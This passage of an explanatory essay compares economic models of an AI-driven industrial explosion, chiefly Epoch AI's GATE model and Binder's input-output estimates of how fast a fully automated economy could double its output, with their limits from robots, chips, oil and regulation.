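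Partial automation can also raise output only so far. If unlimited digital workers did 30% of tasks and people all moved to the remaining 70%, the same capital would produce at most 1.8 times what it could with people alone. At 20% growth a year, output would reach that limit in a little over three years. Further growth would require AI to take over more tasks or the world to build more machines.

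Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model with three additions. In the first, AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other work. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year at around full automation.

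Epoch describes the 12% growth as "on par with peak GDP growth rates observed in East Asian economies". It is somewhat above the 9% or 10% that those economies sustained for decades, and below the 15% of South Korea's and China's best years. This is Epoch's only historical comparison for the speed of growth apart from the recent world average. It describes an output of the model, which wasn't fitted to East Asian growth and doesn't reproduce how it happened. East Asian countries grew by building factories and moving people into them, while the model's economy at that stage grows mostly by running more software.

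GATE's investment predictions can be tested more directly, and they are much too high. In the default run, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, while the model's starting figure for spending on AI hardware is $200 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho attribute the gap to the potential return, since AI that could do all work would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays in wages. Reducing the private rewards for research barely changes the result. Also adding investor uncertainty cuts AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual investment.

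Epoch's researchers say they can't pin down why the model's investment is so far above actual investment, and suggest that the world may be investing too little. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply. But the gap is at least as much evidence against the model as against investors, because an adjustment cost that lets a planner spend a quarter of world output on AI at once might be too weak, or might miss what actually holds investors back.

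### Workers without bodies

*GATE* assumes that software can replace people in every task, so a digital worker in the model can pour steel as soon as there are chips to run it. Epoch says that in practice AI would probably also need equipment such as robots. For an industrial explosion, leaving out this equipment matters more than any of the model's parameters.

Counting robots as ordinary capital wouldn't fix the problem. A billion robots at $50,000 each would cost $50 trillion, about 11% of the world's capital. The formula implies that building them in one year, on top of replacing worn-out equipment, would raise prices by only about 9%, because it compares new capital with all existing capital, including every house and road. If robots were a separate category, starting from the 4 million already in factories, the same formula would put the price at more than a hundred times normal. Neither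 number is a good guide, because an adjustment cost for the whole economy can't represent a shortage of one component, such as precision gears, the scarcest in Denain and Rivière's count.

### Would AI build chip plants faster?

Epoch published two outside reviews of the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on it, thought it handled the most important questions badly, including whether AI could speed up the building of chip plants by automating construction or finding a way around the present supply chain. He said the assumptions effectively ignored superhuman performance, and that the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation.

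The formulas support his point about chip plants. Because *a* and *n* stay the same throughout a simulation, chip plants are as hard to build in a world where AI can do every job as they were for people between 1990 and 2020. If AI engineers made chips as easy to scale up as ordinary goods, adding 100% in a year would cost 1.5 times the normal price instead of ten times. A user can choose lower numbers from the start, but can't make them fall as AI improves. VerWey's plants are good evidence for the years before AI can do this work. How much faster AI would make construction is a guess, as it was for Todd and Forethought.

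The economist Ben Golub was more enthusiastic and recommended publication. He said the formulas for the cost of expanding capital were the least well explained, and called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He also doubted that "digital workers" accumulate, because companies start and stop copies of an AI as needed, while algorithms and specialised equipment build up over time. His version makes it easier to see what limits growth, because the equipment has to be manufactured.

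Potlogea and Ho see criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence in the model. Sceptics say it leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology through the economy, while some AI researchers say it leaves out rapid self-improvement in software and the ways AI could speed up general scientific progress. These omissions push the results in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that their effects are of similar size. For factories, the missing robots probably matter most in the early years, and the missing scientific progress later.

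Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the outputs are not Epoch's forecasts. They depend on the chosen assumptions, and the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. It also advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists, because the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice. The documentation mentions no revision of the adjustment costs. Denain and Rivière's robot forecast, which Epoch published a year after the model, doesn't use an adjustment-cost formula.

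## Can the growth rate of an automated economy be calculated without a precedent?

*GATE* puts nearly all the world's equipment into one stock, so it can't represent a shortage of machine tools separately from a shortage of offices. Binder divides the American economy into about 400 industries and calculates how fast they could expand together if robots and AI did all the work. The calculation requires only official statistics on what each industry buys and what equipment it owns, not data from a past boom. The result, a doubling every year, applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, so Binder also models the change from today's mix.

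### What input-output tables record

An input-output table shows, for example, how much aluminium aircraft makers bought in a year, and how much electricity, ore and machining went into making aluminium. To work out what a thousand more bombers would require, someone can look up the aluminium needed, then the electricity to make it, then the fuel to generate that electricity.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, war planners paid for his tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms, and after 1945 they used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. They had just lived through a mobilisation but still wanted a calculation, presumably because the next war would start from a different economy.

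In 1945 Leontief also projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the inputs industries need per unit of output change slowly enough for a five-year-old input-output table to be useful. It is weaker evidence of how quickly steelmakers could have built new furnaces, which is the harder part of estimating an industrial explosion.

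The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the tables take so long to assemble that the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

### The growth equation

Suppose every industry keeps its present recipe, so that twice as much steel always takes twice as much ore, electricity and equipment. If nothing goes to consumers and all industries expand at the same yearly rate *g*, their output must satisfy

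***x* = *Ax* + *gBx***

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *A* lists the materials and services each industry uses up in making one unit, and *B* lists the capital it must own to make one unit a year. So *Ax* is what all the industries use up, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. The highest growth rate such an economy can sustain is now called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

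An economy with two industries shows how it works. All prices are 1, machinery is the only kind of capital, and nothing wears out.

| To make one unit of | Machinery used up | Materials used up | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Considered alone, the machinery industry could grow 100% a year. It uses up 0.5 of inputs for each unit it makes, which leaves 0.5 to invest, and it owns 0.5 of capital per unit made.

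But machinery makers need materials, and the materials industry needs twice as much capital per unit of output. For the machinery makers to produce 100 units, the materials makers must produce 57.1, of which 40 go to the machinery makers and 17.1 go back into making materials. The two industries use up 15.7 units of machinery, leaving 84.3 as new capital. Together they own 50 + 57.1 = 107.1 units of capital, so growth is 84.3 / 107.1, or about 79% a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in 10.6 months, compared with 8.3 months at 100% growth. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 69%.

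For hundreds of industries a computer solves the same problem, using the formula

***g* = 1 / largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*B***

where *I* is the identity matrix. The term (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ counts the steel in a machine, the coal that went into the steel, the parts that the coal mine used up, and so on back through every supplier. In the two-industry economy the eigenvalue is 1.27, which means that it takes 1.27 units of capital to produce one new unit a year.

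Forethought's ratio of value added to capital in manufacturing resembles the calculation for machinery alone. Including the suppliers slows growth in the example, but in Binder's data the full system grows faster than Forethought's ratio implies, at 61% a year against 48%, even though it also has to cover wear and public infrastructure such as roads. This is probably because the fast-growing mix relies on industries that need little equipment per dollar of output, such as construction.

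### The results for American industry

The tables track 402 industries, and the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 398 that fit the calculation. The result depends on how many hours the equipment runs and on which complications Binder includes. The table below gives output doubling times in years, and each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Today's hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
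|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Time to build and install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The "emergency" column comes from a present-day Census Bureau survey, not wartime data. It shows how much plants could make if they ran day and night with normal breaks for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the second and third columns.

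In the essay, an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which corresponds to doubling every ten months if it reinvested everything. That matches the upper rows of the emergency column. With building times and costlier mining included, an economy reinvesting half its output would take a little over two years to double.

Building times slow growth less than one might expect. Binder estimates that the effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders commit the materials gradually. Even if structures came into use two years after the economy paid for them, output at emergency hours would double in about 1.4 years.

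Robots would be a small industry in this economy, at 1.4% of output, with data centres at another 0.5%. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building, can do the thinking for 130. If both costs were ten times higher, the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* imply that growth at today's hours would fall from 56% to 33% a year and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. This contradicts the essay's claim that such an increase would make no significant difference to growth. The computing figure is especially uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Binder told a reader that a thousandfold higher computing cost could be a strong drag on growth, though he doubted that it would last.

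Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them and got doubling times from 1.0 years for France and Finland to 1.8 for Germany, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data looked faulty. The calculation gives Japan a doubling time of 1.4 years, although the country took eight years to double its output during its fastest sustained growth. Binder couldn't find reliable figures for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because its production uses more labour.

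The calculation covers 398 industries, but the equipment statistics cover only about 70 broad groups, so each industry gets the average for its group. That average can hide products that need unusually expensive plant, such as precision gears.

### Why it would beat every past boom

The existing stock of equipment could grow 61% a year, but the economy that uses it grows by 2% or 3%. By the formula, 3% growth requires reinvesting only about a twentieth of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Binder attributes both this gap and the fact that people consume four-fifths of what they produce to the shortage of workers.

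Past booms eased the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth, but did not remove it. East Asia's stock of machinery grew faster than its workforce, and American war plants drew many of their workers from other industries. If factories could build robots to do the workers' jobs, growth would instead be limited by how fast the equipment could produce more of itself.

This requires automating only part of the economy. The fast-growing mix is mostly heavy industry, as these shares of output from *The AI Industrial Explosion* show.

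| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Whether a machine can replace a doctor or a babysitter has no bearing on how fast an automated economy could grow. The American economy would have to raise machinery's share of output sixteenfold before it could double every year.

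### Getting there from today's economy

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this change would take. It begins with a simplified case in which investors put a share *s* of the economy's output into a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If that sector grows at rate *g* and capital is worth *k* years of output, then

**years until total output doubles = ln(1 + *gk* / *s*) / *g***

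With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, investing 13% of output, roughly what the United States now puts into physical capital, gives 4.5 years. Investing 0.1% gives 12.5 years. The amount invested matters little because the sector's own growth soon far exceeds what investors put in.

The fuller model covers 71 industries. Each year, a planner decides what every industry makes and where new capital goes, while consumption and trade stay at today's level. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because the United States makes so little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities grow slowest among the important industries because they are already large and power stations take a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, and the table gives the years until that output reaches each multiple.

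| Conditions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In these runs, new capital starts work immediately. If it instead starts after half a year, and at most half of output goes to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with emergency hours and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% investment, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

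Raising the investment share above about 70% doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

Binder also tested conversion by letting the planner take existing capital apart and reuse it. This saved a few months at most, even with unrealistically little waste, because most equipment is busy making things people need and much of the other capital is housing. The car plants of 1942 were a different case because closing the car lines freed workers and floor space for a few products the government badly wanted, whereas the planner has robots for labour and is short of power stations. Conversion could still matter a great deal for the first hundred million robots while barely affecting the size of the economy.

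The number of robots in the model passes 20 million in about the fourth year. As a sanity check, Binder compares this with Epoch AI's forecast, which he cites as 5 to 15 million robots a year in 2030, and finds the two broadly comparable. Denain and Rivière based part of that forecast on tanks and fighter planes, so this comparison is the closest link between Binder's estimate and wartime growth rates.

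The model assumes perfect planning, though, so parts for new plants never arrive late and shortages are foreseen years ahead. The wartime economy had idle plants and hoarded materials even under government direction. The model's four years is therefore closer to the fastest possible transition, for the stated recipes and hours, than to a likely one. A good test would be to run the model on the American economy of 1939 and see how much faster it expands than the real economy did.

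### Chips and other bottlenecks

One reader of the first part thought that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, though perhaps not until the fourth doubling, because chip-making is complex and expands slowly. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital required, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an economy can make up for long building times by starting more plants. He admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that in his data a chip shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry.

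The wartime rubber shortage showed that even a small industry can hold back production. Binder's reply is therefore stronger for the long run, when chip makers have had time to build more capacity, than for the first few years.

A related objection is that people will still have to do some of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" would tame a growth explosion, because output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly, however good machines become at the others. The paper is a very preliminary draft from January 2026 and predates Binder's essay.

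Binder answers that workers freed by automation could do the remaining tasks. In his example, one task in twenty still needs people, which allows twentyfold growth, or a little over four doublings. In the transition model at today's hours, utilities would reach that size after about nine years. If one task in five needed people, the limit would be fivefold growth, reached before the seventh year. Weak links could therefore leave the early years unchanged and still stop the explosion soon after it reached full speed, unless AI learned the remaining tasks in the meantime, as Binder expects.

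### Frozen recipes

Binder holds technology fixed and calls this assumption conservative. American firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought a lot of long-lasting machinery to save labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines what would happen if industries could choose their methods again, with cheap robots and scarce capital.

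Automated firms wouldn't need offices, payroll software or lunches for miners, and removing these raises maximum growth from 68% to 88% a year. Binder then assumes that average plants get closer to the best ones, that firms replace durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner, and that they use more robots and less equipment. Together these changes raise maximum growth to between 128% and 141% a year, a doubling in about six months. He is most confident about the savings from offices, and warns against taking the estimates for substituting robots for machinery too seriously.

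An automated economy would grow even faster with older production methods. By the same calculation, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with machines. An old steel mill with ten times the workers and much less machinery would be a bad investment today, but a good one if robots were cheap. Binder used history as a record of production methods, letting a computer choose the cheapest way to make 97 goods from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combined with most of the earlier changes, this gives growth of 169% to 184% a year, or a doubling in under five months.

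These comparisons work well for aluminium or electricity, which have hardly changed. They are weaker for machinery, which Binder compares by inflation-adjusted price, because a machine from 1987 may not be able to make what a modern factory needs. Using only the most comparable goods and removing only what human workers need gives a growth rate of 112%, or a doubling in a little over seven months. His central estimate for all these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months.

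Using a different method, a commenter on the third part had estimated that a machine shop with human workers would take about a year to copy its own equipment. The estimate fell to five weeks if the shop ran day and night and everything was a fifth of normal size, because most industrial processes go faster when the parts are smaller. The five-week figure is for an economy of small machines, which would then have to build a full-sized one.

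Fixed recipes could also make the estimate too high, because new plants may not work as well as old ones while machinery grows from 1% of output to 17%. If plants got a fifth less from their equipment, roughly the productivity loss that Field found for the war, growth in the two-industry example would fall from 79% to 63%. If they also wasted materials in the same proportion, it would fall to 48%, because the losses add up along the supply chain.

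### Running short of oil

Metals would hardly slow growth, because even large increases in the cost of mining them add little to the cost of a machine. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and he estimates that all metals together would lower growth by about two percentage points. Factories could also replace much of the copper with aluminium.

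Oil is the exception. By his estimate, building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, out of about 1.5 trillion that companies could still extract. Growing the economy fivefold would take more oil than companies could extract. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. At emergency hours, and before accounting for building times and consumption, estimated growth falls from 79% a year to 45% with solar panels and batteries and to 50% with nuclear power, so doubling takes about a year and a half. A reader objected that the four hours of battery storage in the solar case wouldn't be nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

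Replacing fossil fuels would also raise electricity demand by about 42%. The transition model leaves out this extra demand, although utilities are the slowest industry in the model. If governments insisted on clean power from the start, the first doubling would probably take longer than four years.

### Would anyone let it happen?

Another reader asked Binder who would buy everything, since no one wants a new car every other day. Other commenters answered that arms races have no natural limit. The essay also notes that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, enough for between three and four doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend increasingly on new wants, such as custom-built mansions, or on governments and companies that wanted size for its own sake.

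Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. Countries that held back would fall behind, and the temptation to go ahead would remain even if the United States and China agreed to stop. He thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere.

The last claim is doubtful for the early years. Binder's model describes a country that already makes nearly everything it needs, but a small permissive state would have to import its first machine tools and chips. The few countries that make the most advanced ones could refuse to sell them, and an export ban would be easier to enforce than a worldwide ban on robots.

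He likewise argues that a few years of slow adoption by companies would matter little, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for estimating when the economy will be transformed, but the delay has a large effect on estimates of how fast. Three years of slow adoption before a four-year first doubling would mean that the economy takes seven years to double.

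Forethought's podcast covered the series in a July 2026 interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder concedes much of this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.
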